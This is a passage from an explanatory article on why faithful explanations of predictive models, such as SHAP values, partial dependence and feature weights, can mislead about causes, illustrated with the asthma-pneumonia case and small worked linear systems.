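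The project's members had seen this difficulty. Ambrosino and colleagues warned in 1995 that relying on a model trained only on inpatients means assuming that low-risk patients would not die more often at home, and Cooper and colleagues stated the same assumption in 1997. If the intensive-care explanation is right, asthmatics are a clear counterexample. Cooper and colleagues added that the ideal data will probably never exist, because it would be unethical to choose at random whom to send home when some patients are severely ill. They suggested instead giving the model to a random selection of doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. This would test whether the model helps overall, but would not directly give the height of the asthma graph.

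In the 2005 study, which included people treated at home, the neural net recommended home treatment for 394 of 686 patients. Doctors had treated 132 of these 394 in hospital. Cooper and colleagues assumed that the 132 would have fared equally well at home, and from this and other assumptions they estimated savings of about $1.5 billion a year across American emergency departments. They listed their assumptions and called the result preliminary.

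Testing the edited model on held-back patients would not show whether the edit made it safer for deciding on admissions. Those patients received the same care as the ones in the training data, so an edit that makes the model safer will probably make it look less accurate.

Caruana advises against leaving asthma out of the data from the start, because that makes the problem harder to see and correct. The model could still learn part of the pattern from features that go along with asthma, such as wheezing. Caruana recommends training with the suspect feature included and editing its graph afterwards. But editing the asthma graph may not remove the whole pattern, since some of it may already be in the graph for wheezing.

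### A good model for an insurer

Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. Caruana said in the same talk that the unedited version is a good model for health insurers but not for hospital admissions.

For example, suppose that of 100 asthmatic patients with pneumonia, 5 die under the care that hospitals now give them, and 20 would die if they stayed at home. An insurer who wants to predict the number of deaths needs the first figure, and a model trained on hospital records will predict it. The insurer isn't changing anyone's treatment, so it doesn't matter why the figure is low.

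A triage nurse deciding which patients to send home needs to compare the 20 deaths expected if 100 asthmatics are sent home with the 5 expected if they are treated as usual. The model predicts only the 5, which is well below the average of about 11. If the nurse sends all 100 home because of this, 15 more people die. The insurer's forecast would then be wrong too, because it was accurate only while hospitals kept treating asthmatics as they had before.

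The insurer wants P(Y | X = x), while the nurse wants P(Y | X = x, do(home)) and P(Y | X = x, do(hospital)). The nurse is deciding where to treat the patient, and no one is proposing to change whether the patient has asthma. So even a perfect estimate of what asthma does to the lungs would not be enough, because the nurse also has to know how much hospital care helps.

### Jumps at round numbers

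Caruana has since examined readable models of intensive care, childbirth, cancer and COVID-19, and says treatment effects are everywhere in medical data. In the interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana says every model trained on medical data has learned about half a dozen things that are "statistically true in the data" but wrong for the model's purpose. This claim is based on one researcher's experience rather than a count, though Caruana has probably looked at more of these graphs than almost anyone.

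The pneumonia model's risk score jumps slightly at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggested in 2015 that the first jump might reflect retirement at around 65, with its changes in activity and health insurance. They suggested that the second might arise because doctors treat people over 85 differently, but allowed that it might be an artefact, since the estimates are less certain at that age.

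By 2022 Caruana was warning, in the slides of *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, that jumps at round numbers are "almost always" due to human, social or policy effects. This makes sense, because pension rules and treatment guidelines often change at a particular birthday, while bodies don't change that abruptly. The talk gives no figures for how often the rule holds.

A jump like this is a useful clue that people's decisions have shaped the data, but it doesn't identify which decisions. The rise at 67 would look the same whether it came from retired people moving less, a change of insurer or a delay in seeing a doctor, and a hospital that wanted to reduce deaths would need to know the cause.

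## Why a correct account of a model can be wrong about causes

People can dispute how much of the asthma pattern in hospital records came from treatment. In an invented system, the causes are known because the person who writes the equations chooses them. So anyone can compare the true effects with a complete description of a model trained on data from that system.

The systems below combine terms that are independent of each other, average zero, have a variance of 1 and follow a bell curve. An equation such as X = Y + N means that nature produces X by adding Y and N, so changing Y changes X, while changing X does nothing to Y. For a model with one feature, the weight that minimises the squared error is

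weight = Cov(X, Y) / Var(X)

The variance of a sum of independent terms is the sum of their variances. The covariance of two sums depends only on the terms they share. Because every variable follows a bell curve, no curved function predicts better than the best straight line, so a neural network with unlimited data would make the same predictions. The model's weights are a complete and faithful explanation of it. Since every feature averages zero, the SHAP credit that the software usually computes for a feature is its weight times its value.

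### Predicting an illness from its symptom

Let Y be the severity of an illness and X a symptom that also varies for other reasons:

X = Y + N

Cov(X, Y) = 1 and Var(X) = 2, so the weight is 0.5 and the model is Ŷ = 0.5X. Its mean squared error is 0.5, compared with 1 for always guessing the average Y.

The claim about the model is true, since entering a symptom two units higher raises the predicted severity by one. The claim of association is also true. But the causal claim is false, because a drug that lowers the symptom by two units doesn't change the illness. The 0.5 isn't the effect of the illness on the symptom either, since that effect is 1.

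A symptom also distorts the weight of a real cause. Add an exposure A, so that Y = A + N₁ and X = Y + N₂. For someone with a known exposure, the model has to estimate N₁ from X − A, which equals N₁ + N₂, and the best estimate is half of it. The best predictor is therefore

Ŷ = A + 0.5(X − A) = 0.5A + 0.5X

The exposure has an effect of 1 and the symptom has none, but the model gives them equal weights. A model without the symptom would give the exposure its correct weight of 1 but predict less well.

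People can mistake a model's weights for causal effects even when the model is complex, though the resemblance is easier to see in simple models. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, contrasted statisticians who assume a particular process behind the data with those who treat the process as unknown and use algorithms. Bonvini, Mishler and Kennedy (2021), in *Comment on "Statistical Modeling"*, take Breiman to think that algorithms avoid this mistake because they don't give users parameters to misinterpret. They disagree, because researchers have since developed many ways to extract feature weights and importance scores from complex models, and people can misread those in the same way.

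Their argument has the same structure as the symptom example. If Y causes X and a model predicts Y from X, then any summary of the model, whether a regression coefficient or an importance score for a random forest, is wrong as a measure of X's effect on Y, because X has no effect on Y. They conclude that "it is always possible to misread causality into a predictive model", and that analysts should state the assumptions a causal conclusion needs. They also defend simple models, arguing that a linear regression can be a good approximation for prediction without anyone believing that nature works by that equation.

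### Two worlds with the same data

The children's shoes were a case of confounding with two ages and two shoe sizes. In the present notation, let U be the common cause:

X = U + N₁

Y = 2U + N₂

The shared term gives Cov(X, Y) = 2, and Var(X) = 2, so the model gives X a weight of 1. Using X lowers the squared error from 5 to 3. The claims about the model and about association are therefore true, but the causal claim is false because changing X does nothing to Y. If the model also had U as an input, it would give U a weight of 2 and X a weight of 0.

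A better explanation method could not detect the missing U, because X and Y can vary together in exactly the same way in a world without U. Suppose X is the sum of two independent terms and Y is X plus three more such terms. X now affects Y, with an effect of exactly 1, but Var(X) is still 2, Var(Y) is still 5 and Cov(X, Y) is still 2. For bell-curve variables with averages of zero, those three numbers determine everything about how X and Y vary together.

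The two worlds therefore produce the same data, the same model and the same explanation. The effect of X is 0 in one and 1 in the other. No method that examines only the model and its training data can tell them apart, however faithful it is. (If the terms don't follow a bell curve, some statistical methods can recover causal directions from data, but they need other assumptions.)

If an algorithm is in effect tracking an omitted variable, an input correlated with that variable may look important in a way that doesn't "support generalization or guide action" (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020, *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*).

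Sani and colleagues also point out that confounding can make even a claim about the model wrong when an explanation uses concepts that are not the model's actual inputs. An image classifier takes pixels as its inputs, but a person may want to know whether it responds to the colour of a bird's wing. Nobody can change wing colour in an existing collection of photographs as easily as they can type a new income into a form, and wing colour might correlate with the prediction only because something else in the picture affects both. Their method searches for causes of the prediction, not of the outcome.

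### A feature that only removes noise

In the examples so far, the explanation was correct if read as a claim about association, though not as one about causation. With a suppressor variable, both readings are wrong.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a doctor who measures a patient's blood glucose to find out whether the patient has diabetes. The patient has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast, and carbohydrates raise the reading as well. In a simplified version, let Y be the severity of the diabetes, C the carbohydrates eaten and G the glucose reading, with C independent of Y:

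G = Y + C

Using glucose alone, the best model is 0.5G and its squared error is 0.5. Given both features, the model can subtract the breakfast:

Ŷ = G − C

The model is always exactly right. Its weights are 1 for glucose and −1 for carbohydrates, so a faithful explanation of a low prediction could be that the patient ate a large breakfast.

That is true of the model, because raising the carbohydrate entry and leaving the glucose entry alone lowers the prediction. It is false as a claim of association, since people who eat large breakfasts are exactly as ill as everybody else, and it is also false as a causal claim. A narrower association does hold among patients with the same glucose reading. Those who ate more are less ill, because breakfast accounts for more of their reading.

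Eating more wouldn't even change the model's output, because an extra unit of carbohydrates raises both C and G by one, and the two changes cancel. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about an almost identical system. The weight of −1 describes the effect of changing C in the patient's record while G stays fixed, and eating a different breakfast would change both.

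Brain researchers had met the problem earlier. They train classifiers to work out from brain recordings what a person is doing, and often take a large weight on a sensor as evidence that the relevant activity occurs there. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut in the wrong place. In their simplest example, one channel records the signal plus interference from the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier gives them weights of 1 and −1 to cancel the heartbeat, so the second channel gets as large a weight as the first even though it contains no signal.

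In another of their examples, the uninformative channel gets twice the weight of the informative one. The uninformative channel's correlation with the condition is 0.04, compared with 0.83 for the informative channel and 0.92 for the best combination of the two. The factor of two partly reflects the units, because the uninformative channel varies much less. Multiplying each weight by its channel's standard deviation gives about 1.8 for the informative channel and 0.8 for the other. This result is less striking, but 0.8 is still well above zero for a channel with no information about the condition.

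Their remedy for linear models replaces each weight with a number based on the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the breakfast example, Cov(G, Ŷ) = 1 and Cov(C, Ŷ) = 0, so breakfast drops out of the explanation. The symptom from the earlier example would remain, since it really is associated with the illness. Readers can therefore safely interpret the new numbers as showing association, but not causation.

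### Which explanation methods credit the suppressor

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) mathematically derived the outputs of more than ten explanation methods for a system with one informative feature and one suppressor. SHAP, partial dependence, counterfactual explanations and LIME, which approximates a complicated model with a simple one near a single case, all assigned the suppressor non-zero importance. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), had found by experiment that many popular methods do poorly when suppressors are present.

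A partial dependence graph sets everyone's carbohydrate entry to c and leaves their glucose readings alone. The average of G − c is then −c, so the graph slopes steeply downwards. A related graph averages the predictions only for people who actually ate c. Their glucose readings are higher by c on average, which cancels the −c and makes the graph flat. Both graphs are correct, but only the flat one is informative about association.

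Wilming and colleagues found that a few methods gave the suppressor exactly zero importance, and all of them used the correlations in the training data. Using these correlations isn't enough, though, because a version of SHAP that accounts for them still gave the suppressor nonzero importance. Their proof covers a linear system with two features, and they don't expect real suppressors to be perfectly uncorrelated with the outcome.

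Testing an explanation's faithfulness doesn't reveal the problem. One common test scrambles a feature and measures how much worse the model predicts. Shuffling the carbohydrate entries among patients makes the model subtract the wrong patient's value, which raises its squared error from 0 to 2. Guessing the average for every patient would give an error of only 1. The test correctly shows that the model depends heavily on C, but a reader learns nothing about diabetes from that result.

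### Taking the credit away from breakfast

Shapley attribution credits a feature with the change in the prediction when its value becomes known, averaged over the orders in which the features could become known. Martin and Haufe apply this to the best available prediction at each step. For example, if a patient has no diabetes beyond the average (Y = 0) and ate a large breakfast (C = 2), then G = 2.

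If carbohydrates become known first, the prediction stays at 0, because carbohydrates alone carry no information. If glucose becomes known first, the prediction rises to 0.5 × 2 = 1, and learning the carbohydrates then lowers it to 0. The credit for carbohydrates is the average of the two changes they produce, 0 and −1, which is −0.5. The same steps give glucose a credit of +0.5.

Martin and Haufe's correction, the cc-Shapley value, applies Pearl's do-operation to the features that are already known, here glucose, instead of observing them. A glucose level that somebody has set gives no information about diabetes or breakfast, so learning about breakfast no longer changes the prediction.

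| Method | Credit for glucose | Credit for carbohydrates |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP as usually computed (weight times value) | +2 | −2 |
| Shapley values from observed averages | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| cc-Shapley values | +0.5 | 0 |

Martin and Haufe prove that any feature with no causal or confounded connection to the outcome gets a cc-Shapley value of zero. However, the credits no longer add up to the prediction (here they sum to 0.5 instead of 0). The method also requires the causal diagram for the features and the outcome, with no hidden common causes, and two trained models for every combination of features.

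Even the corrected values don't measure causal effects. Glucose still gets a credit of +0.5, although in this system lowering a patient's glucose would do nothing to the underlying diabetes. The corrected values again support a claim of association, but choosing a treatment requires the causal diagram itself.

Suppression can also reverse the sign of a genuine cause. Martin and Haufe simulated patients whose body mass index (BMI) raised both their risk of diabetes and their blood glucose, and the ordinary Shapley values gave a high BMI negative credit. A small system shows how this can happen. Let B be BMI and suppose

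Y = B + N₁

G = Y + 2B + N₂

Raising B by one raises Y by one. But G equals 3B + N₁ + N₂, so a model with both features estimates N₁ as half of G − 3B:

Ŷ = B + 0.5(G − 3B) = 0.5G − 0.5B

The weight on BMI is −0.5. Someone who read it as an association or an effect would get the direction wrong, even though BMI is a cause and the model is the best possible one. A patient who acted on that reading might decide there is no reason to lose weight.

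### A cause with a weight of zero

A reader can also go wrong about a feature that the explanation leaves out. Suppose that salt intake X affects the risk of stroke Y only by raising blood pressure M:

M = X + N₁

Y = M + N₂

An extra unit of salt raises Y by one. But once the model has blood pressure (M) as an input, salt adds nothing to the prediction. The best predictor is then Ŷ = M, which gives salt a weight of 0 and blood pressure a weight of 1.

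Changing the salt entry while keeping the blood pressure entry fixed does not change the model's output. A reader would be wrong to infer from this that salt is unrelated to strokes, because Cov(X, Y) = 1, or that cutting down on salt is useless. The correct causal conclusion is the narrower one that salt affects strokes only through blood pressure.

Removing blood pressure from the model would give salt a weight of 1, which is its true effect. If the clinic's cuff adds an error, so that the recorded pressure is M + N₃, the best predictor gives salt and the recorded pressure a weight of 0.5 each. The weight on salt therefore ranges from 0 to 1 depending on how accurately the clinic measures blood pressure, even though salt's effect is always 1.

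The asthma rule may be a case of mediation in which the records left out the mediator, treatment, so the effect of treatment appeared to be an effect of asthma.

*Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) generalised these points to models that predict a person's response from brain activity. Its counterexamples show that the best predictor can use features that are not causes and leave out features that are. The argument also covers non-linear models.

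They suggest comparing the predictor with the plain associations between each feature and the response. Under their assumptions, a feature that is associated with the response but adds nothing to the predictor can't be a direct cause. Salt would fit this description, so it could be at most an indirect cause. They couldn't distinguish indirect causes from features that only share a hidden common cause with the response.

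Weichwald and colleagues also found this pattern in recordings from 18 volunteers, whom they instructed either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. They compared the two kinds of model to learn what the instruction affected, and concluded that rhythms in some higher brain areas responded to it only through other brain processes. A researcher who looked only at the features needed to decode the instruction could have missed those areas.

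### Different reasons for the same prediction

The two Titanic rule lists made identical predictions and gave different reasons for them. The algebra shows how easily this happens. Suppose that everyone in a dataset smokes exactly as many cigarettes as they buy, so that cigarettes smoked (X₁) and cigarettes bought (X₂) are always equal, and that only smoking affects a person's lung damage: Y = X₁ + N. Then every model of the form

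Ŷ = aX₁ + (1 − a)X₂

makes the same predictions for everybody, whatever the value of a. With a = 1 the reason for a high prediction is smoking, and with a = 0 it is shopping. With a = 5, the weight on cigarettes bought is −4, as if buying them were good for the lungs.

Each explanation correctly describes its own model. The explanations for a = 1 and a = 0 are also correct as claims about association, because both features are associated with lung damage, but the explanation for a = 5 is wrong about X₂. Only the explanation for a = 1 is correct as a claim about causes, and the data give no reason to prefer that value of a.

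An analyst's technical choices can accidentally determine how a model divides credit between smoking and shopping. L2 regularisation, a common technique to stop a model from fitting noise, penalises the sum of the squared weights. With weights of a and 1 − a, that sum is a² + (1 − a)², which is smallest at a = 0.5, so the technique would divide the credit equally.

This matters even when features are only near copies of each other. If X₂ = X₁ + 0.1N₂, the best model that uses only cigarettes bought has a squared error of 1.01, compared with 1.00 for the best model that uses cigarettes smoked. With a few hundred patients, an analyst could easily pick the wrong one.

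In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2025) measured the effect of such choices on real data. He trained 10,000 regularised logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by gene activity, using 100 strengths of regularisation on each of 100 divisions of the patients. Average accuracy was about 98%, and differed by only 0.21 percentage points between the strongly and weakly regularised models. But the gene HMGCS2 was among the 50 most important genes in 73 of the 100 divisions under strong regularisation and in none under weak regularisation. Another gene, CCK, was among the top 50 in 2 divisions under strong regularisation and 87 under weak.

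Researchers often average the explanations of many models, hoping for a stable answer. When Bensmail simulated this practice, HMGCS2 appeared in none of 50 reports, and the average most resembled the models near the middle of the range of settings the analyst happened to try. As *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) notes, there may be many equally good ways to combine models, so the ambiguity can reappear in the choice of combination.

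None of this establishes which genes cause cancer. Agreement between models would remove only one source of error. A gene that every accurate model used could still be responding to the tumour rather than causing it, like the symptom in the first example.

The problem also arises outside genetics. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, found that nearly equally good models can lead to "inconsistent and even contradicting explanations". Higher accuracy doesn't necessarily help. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) reports that the preceding decade had contradicted the hope that models would have to imitate nature's workings more closely as their predictions improved.

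### How often, and for whom

This kind of derivation proves only that such errors can happen. The systems above have two or three variables and round numbers, and other numbers could make the errors smaller. If breakfast contributed only a tenth as much to the glucose reading, and the meter added an error with a variance of 1, the weight on carbohydrates would be −0.05 instead of −1, and few readers would base a theory on a weight that small.

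We have only rough estimates of how common these structures are. Haufe and colleagues wrote in 2024 that suppressors "occur widely in real-world datasets". In their example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and a model uses age to adjust for the normal rise in blood pressure over a lifetime. Their claim is plausible, but they don't report how many datasets contain suppressors. There is somewhat better evidence on how often many models are equally accurate. According to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), researchers have proved in specific cases that noisy processes tend to produce data that many models fit about equally well, and most data about people are noisy. Reversed causal direction and confounding are clearly common in medicine, where symptoms and test results are standard inputs, though the size of their effect in any given model is usually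 unknown.

The algebra also doesn't cover how readers interpret explanations. Hardly anyone would conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes, but few readers know enough about HMGCS2 to catch a similar mistake. Wilming and colleagues assume that people told that a feature is important take it to be associated with the outcome. Bonvini and colleagues suspect that people commonly read importance scores as causal, but say they haven't tried to verify this.

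## When an explanation of a model does inform us about the world

A model that predicts reading ability from shoe size alone misleads anyone who wants to help children read. If the model also takes the child's age as an input, changing the shoe size entered no longer changes the prediction. Changing a child's real shoes wouldn't change the child's reading ability either, so a faithful explanation of this second model is also right about the world.

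In *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, Zhao and Hastie (2019) worked out when analysts can expect this agreement. They started from the fact that partial dependence has the same form as a formula for estimating causal effects, which they call a curious coincidence.

### Partial dependence and the back-door formula

Let X be the feature of interest and Z all the model's other features. Partial dependence averages the model's predictions with X set to x for everyone:

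PD(x) = Σ f(x, z) · P(z)

Pearl's back-door adjustment formula gives the average outcome if someone set X to x for everybody:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ E[Y | X = x, Z = z] · P(z)

The shoe calculation that gave 55% for both sizes used this formula, and so did the standardised survival rates for the Titanic. The two right-hand sides differ only in that the first contains the model's prediction and the second contains the true average outcome among cases with the same features. Under squared loss, a perfect learner predicts that average.

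The back-door formula holds only for some choices of Z. To see why, start from a version that is always true:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ E[Y | do(X = x), Z = z] · P(z | do(X = x))

If X has no effect on any feature in Z, setting X leaves those features unchanged, so P(z | do(X = x)) equals P(z). If Z also blocks every confounding path, meaning every chain of causal links that connects X to Y and begins with a cause of X, then the other term, E[Y | do(X = x), Z = z], equals E[Y | X = x, Z = z]. This is because, among people with the same z, those who happen to have the value x are comparable to those whose value someone would set to x.

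Partial dependence is therefore the true causal curve if the model has learned the true averages, Z blocks every confounding path, and nothing in Z is an effect of X.

### What the conditions require in practice

A model can have a low test error without having learned the averages that partial dependence relies on. Test error is measured only on cases that occur, but partial dependence also uses predictions for combinations of features that rarely or never occur. Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables”*, therefore also requires overlap, which means that each value of X must have some chance of occurring whatever a person's other features are.

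The example in which everyone smokes exactly as many cigarettes as they buy has no overlap. Nobody in the data buys twenty cigarettes and smokes none, so the model's prediction for such a person depends on the analyst's technical choices, and so does the partial dependence.

No test on the data can confirm that Z blocks every confounding path, because the missing confounder may be something nobody recorded. Adding a feature can also create confounding, so including every available feature isn't a safe default. Suppose that poor pupils get less private tutoring, that talented pupils get better grades, and that a school gives scholarships to pupils who are poor or talented. Any scholarship holder who isn't poor must then be talented. These pupils also get more tutoring than the poor scholarship holders, so a model with scholarships as an input will associate tutoring with better grades even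 if tutoring is useless. Leaving scholarships out removes the problem. Zhao and Hastie draw a diagram with this kind of path.

The rule against including effects of X as inputs excludes many good predictive models, because people who build them include any input that lowers the error. In the earlier example of an exposure that causes an illness, the symptom was an effect of the exposure, and adding it to the model cut the exposure's weight from the correct value of 1 to 0.5.

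A model can meet the conditions for one feature but not for another. In the earlier stroke model, partial dependence on blood pressure shows the true effect, but partial dependence on salt is flat because salt acts only through blood pressure. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) shows more generally that partial dependence gives a feature's direct effect on the model's output, with the other features held at their original values. To get the total effect of salt, the analyst must also let the new salt intake change the blood pressure entry, which requires a causal model of the features.

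This is easiest when X is randomised. If a hospital assigns a drug by tossing a coin, nothing that affects the patient's health also affects the coin, so there are no confounding paths to block. The analyst only has to keep effects of the drug out of the model and fit the model well.

### House prices and headlines

Zhao and Hastie tried the idea on public datasets. Using one that covers 506 areas around Boston, they fitted three kinds of model to study how air pollution affects house prices. The partial dependence of price on pollution was roughly flat until pollution reached a fairly high level, then dropped. To interpret this causally, they assumed that pollution affects none of the other features and that those features block every confounding path. They acknowledged that such assumptions were subjective judgements and that remaining confounding might explain the drop. The first assumption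 may be false, because one of the features is the share of lower-class residents, which pollution affects if dirty air drives richer people away.

The same data show how much a total effect can differ from a direct one. House prices are higher in areas farther from Boston's main employment centres. But when Zhao and Hastie varied only the distance, the model predicted higher prices very close to the centres. They suggest that people will pay more to live near the city when districts are otherwise alike, but city districts have drawbacks, such as crime, that lower prices overall. Both results could be correct, and a reader who confuses them would get the direction of the effect wrong.

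Another dataset covers 39,797 news articles and how often people shared them. In a simple comparison, articles with emotionally extreme headlines got up to 30% more shares, but the effect estimated by partial dependence was at most 10%. Zhao and Hastie treated all the other features as possible confounders, reasoning that editors usually settle the headline near the end. The smaller estimate is a more credible measure of the causal effect, though an unrecorded feature of the story, such as how shocking the events were, could still account for some of it.

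They conclude that these plots can suggest causal hypotheses but should not replace an experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

### What a model can teach about associations

Many scientific questions are less ambitious. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe an imaginary researcher, Laura, who uses real school records from Portugal to study how maths grades vary with grades in Portuguese. Her neural network uses all the available features and has a squared error of 8.9, compared with 16.0 for a linear model that uses only the Portuguese grade. Nobody can read the network's weights, but Laura can still use its predictions. She averages them over the other features as these occur among pupils with a given Portuguese grade:

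E[Y | X = x] = Σ E[Y | X = x, Z = z] · P(z | x)

The model's prediction f(x, z) again replaces the average inside the sum. The only difference from partial dependence is that the weight is P(z | x) instead of P(z). For the model that uses both age and shoe size, Laura's average reproduces the gap in reading between children in large and small shoes, while partial dependence shows no gap. An analyst can therefore get both the correct association and the correct causal effect from the same model by averaging its predictions with different weights.

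Estimating the association requires fewer assumptions. Laura's average is right about it even if Z leaves out confounders or includes effects of X, as long as the model is accurate and she knows how the other features vary with X. Freiesleben and colleagues' core position is that explanation methods which sample the other features conditionally can support conclusions about associations in the world, but causal conclusions need something more.

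They also show how to estimate the error. Laura's curve is fairly reliable for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 (out of 20) and unreliable outside that range, where there are few pupils. The interval that allows for errors in the model assumes that training finds the best model on average, which they admit nobody can test.

Laura could have skipped the network and averaged the maths grades of pupils at each Portuguese grade. Freiesleben and colleagues advise against using a model when other means give a more reliable answer. They expect using a model to be worthwhile when outcomes are hard to measure or lie in the future, since the model can then fill gaps in the data.

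They distinguish this kind of inference from auditing, in which someone checks a model for bugs or unlawful behaviour. An auditor may reasonably feed the model impossible combinations of features to see what it predicts. A scientist who wants to learn about pupils shouldn't rely on those predictions, because the training data contained no such combinations.

### Shapley credits for two correlated features

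Researchers have long disputed which of two averages to use in Shapley attribution. To compute a feature's credit, the software estimates the model's average prediction when some features are unknown. Marginal sampling fills in the unknown features with values from the whole dataset, ignoring the known ones, while conditional sampling uses values that are likely given the known ones.

The stroke model Ŷ = M uses blood pressure M and ignores salt intake. For a patient whose salt intake and blood pressure are each one unit above average, the prediction is also one unit above average. With marginal sampling, learning the salt intake never changes the expected prediction, so salt gets a credit of 0 and blood pressure gets 1.

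With conditional sampling, learning the salt intake first raises the expected blood pressure by one unit, so the expected prediction rises by 1. If the blood pressure is already known, learning the salt intake doesn't change the prediction. Salt's credit is the average of 1 and 0, which is 0.5, and blood pressure gets the other 0.5.

Janzing and colleagues object to giving any credit to an input that the model ignores, as in their example of two inputs that always agree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the opposing view of Aas, Jullum and Løland, who work on risk management and object that marginal sampling tests the model on cases that never occur. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, repeats Hooker and Mentch's example in which shuffling a pregnancy column makes the model make predictions for pregnant men.

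Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that both methods are useful, for different purposes. They trained a model on loan records, then changed imaginary applicants' features to the average value one at a time, starting with the feature each method ranked as most important. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when marginal sampling had ranked the features, as one would expect, because conditional sampling can give a high rank to a feature the model doesn't use. The test measured only the model's predictions, so it doesn't show that the changes would have helped anyone repay a loan.

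One scientific example used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The fitted model was a type that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Conditional sampling found more of the 40 than marginal sampling did, because it shared the credit within each group. But the simulation favoured a causal reading. The response was the sum of the 40 genes plus noise, so it did not affect any gene, and no hidden factor affected both the genes and the response.

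Conditional credit for an unused feature can also help reveal bias. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths among 25,535 Americans with a model that did not use body mass index, yet conditional sampling still gave body mass index some credit because it was correlated with the model's inputs. They point out that the same method could reveal a model's indirect dependence on a sensitive feature that its developers deliberately left out.

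### Watson's case for conditional methods

Watson thinks the dispute comes from confusing questions about the model with questions about the system it describes. In Watson's example, a model diagnoses a patient called Jack with a rare disease, partly because of his heart rate. Jack may want to know what the model responded to, or what is going on in his body. Watson recommends marginal measures for the first question and conditional measures for the second, since those are needed "to find the right causal structure".

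Freiesleben and colleagues agree that conditional methods should be used to learn about the world, but they deny that these methods reveal causes without further assumptions. The shoe and salt examples support the second point. Conditional sampling would credit shoe size even in the model that uses only age, because shoe size carries information about age. It also gives salt a credit of 0.5 whether salt raises blood pressure or a diet of ready meals raises both salt intake and blood pressure.

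Watson's stricter formal definition of a conditional measure tests whether a feature still carries information about the outcome once all the other features are known. Shoe size would correctly fail this test, given age. But salt would also fail it, given blood pressure, even though salt causes strokes. A symptom of an illness would pass without causing it.

Watson also tells researchers to build a causal model of the system before they apply conditional tests, which narrows the disagreement. That causal model supplies the assumptions that Freiesleben and colleagues say are missing. It also determines which way of averaging is appropriate. Under the back-door conditions, this is the marginal average, which Watson reserves for questions about the model being explained.

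### Adding a causal graph

In 2020 Heskes and colleagues proposed causal Shapley values, which use a graph of how the features affect each other. When a feature becomes known, the software treats it as if someone had set it, and changes only the features that the graph places downstream of it. The result for the salt patient depends on the arrow between the two features:

| Method | Credit for salt | Credit for blood pressure |
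|---|---|---|
| Marginal sampling | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional sampling | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Causal, if salt affects blood pressure | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Causal, if blood pressure affects salt | 0 | 1 |

Causal Shapley values with the correct arrow give salt credit because salt affects the other feature, while conditional sampling gives it credit because the two are correlated. If the two features instead shared a common cause, conditional sampling would still give salt 0.5, but causal Shapley values would give it 0. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) works through a case with a common cause, in which setting the unused feature has no effect on the prediction.

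If the analyst draws the causal arrow in the wrong direction, salt loses its credit and a patient may conclude that diet doesn't matter. The analyst couldn't detect the mistake from the output, because the credits would still add up to the prediction. If the variables are normally distributed, the data wouldn't reveal it either, because both directions fit equally well.

Zhao gives a starker example, in which the features are not correlated at all. Let X₁ and X₂ be fair coin tosses, recorded as +1 or −1, and let the model output X₂ as its prediction. If the tosses are separate, changing X₁ does not change the prediction. But suppose X₂ is the product of X₁ and a third toss that nobody recorded. X₁ and X₂ are still independent, so the data look the same, yet reversing X₁ now always reverses the prediction.

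Even a correct graph of the features doesn't ensure that the credits show what affects the outcome. Freiesleben and colleagues note that much of the work on causality in explanations, including that of Heskes and colleagues, concerns causal effects on the model's prediction. If a model predicts an illness from its only symptom, the graph of the features has a single node and can't be wrong, but the symptom still gets all the credit even though it doesn't cause the illness.

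### Models that have to cope with change

So far the analyst has supplied the causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that in some circumstances the learner must have acquired it. They consider an agent that observes some variables and chooses an action, in an environment where someone can intervene on the variables, for instance by fixing one at a value. If the agent does nearly as well as possible under every such intervention and every mixture of them, an outsider can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's choices. The reconstruction becomes more accurate as the agent's performance approaches the best possible.

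The two earlier worlds, which have identical data but in which the effect of X on Y is 0 and 1 respectively, show why. If someone sets X to 2, the best prediction of Y is 0 in the first world and 2 in the second. An agent that predicts Y correctly in whichever world it is in must have information that ordinary training data don't contain, and an observer can learn the effect of X from its prediction.

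The theorem also requires that the agent's action not affect the variables that determine how good the action is, which is normally true of a pure prediction. The best action must depend on the state of the environment, since otherwise the agent could do well without learning anything. The result holds for almost all environments, with exceptions where probabilities happen to cancel exactly.

Ordinary predictors rarely come close to meeting the main condition. Developers train them on one set of records and test them on more records of the same kind. For example, researchers tested the pneumonia models only on patients who received the usual care. High accuracy on held-back patients is therefore no evidence of causal knowledge in the theorem's sense. Success at one or two new hospitals is no evidence either, because it falls far short of success under every possible intervention.

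Even when an agent meets the condition, the causal information is in how its choices vary across environments. A SHAP explanation of a single prediction need not contain that information.

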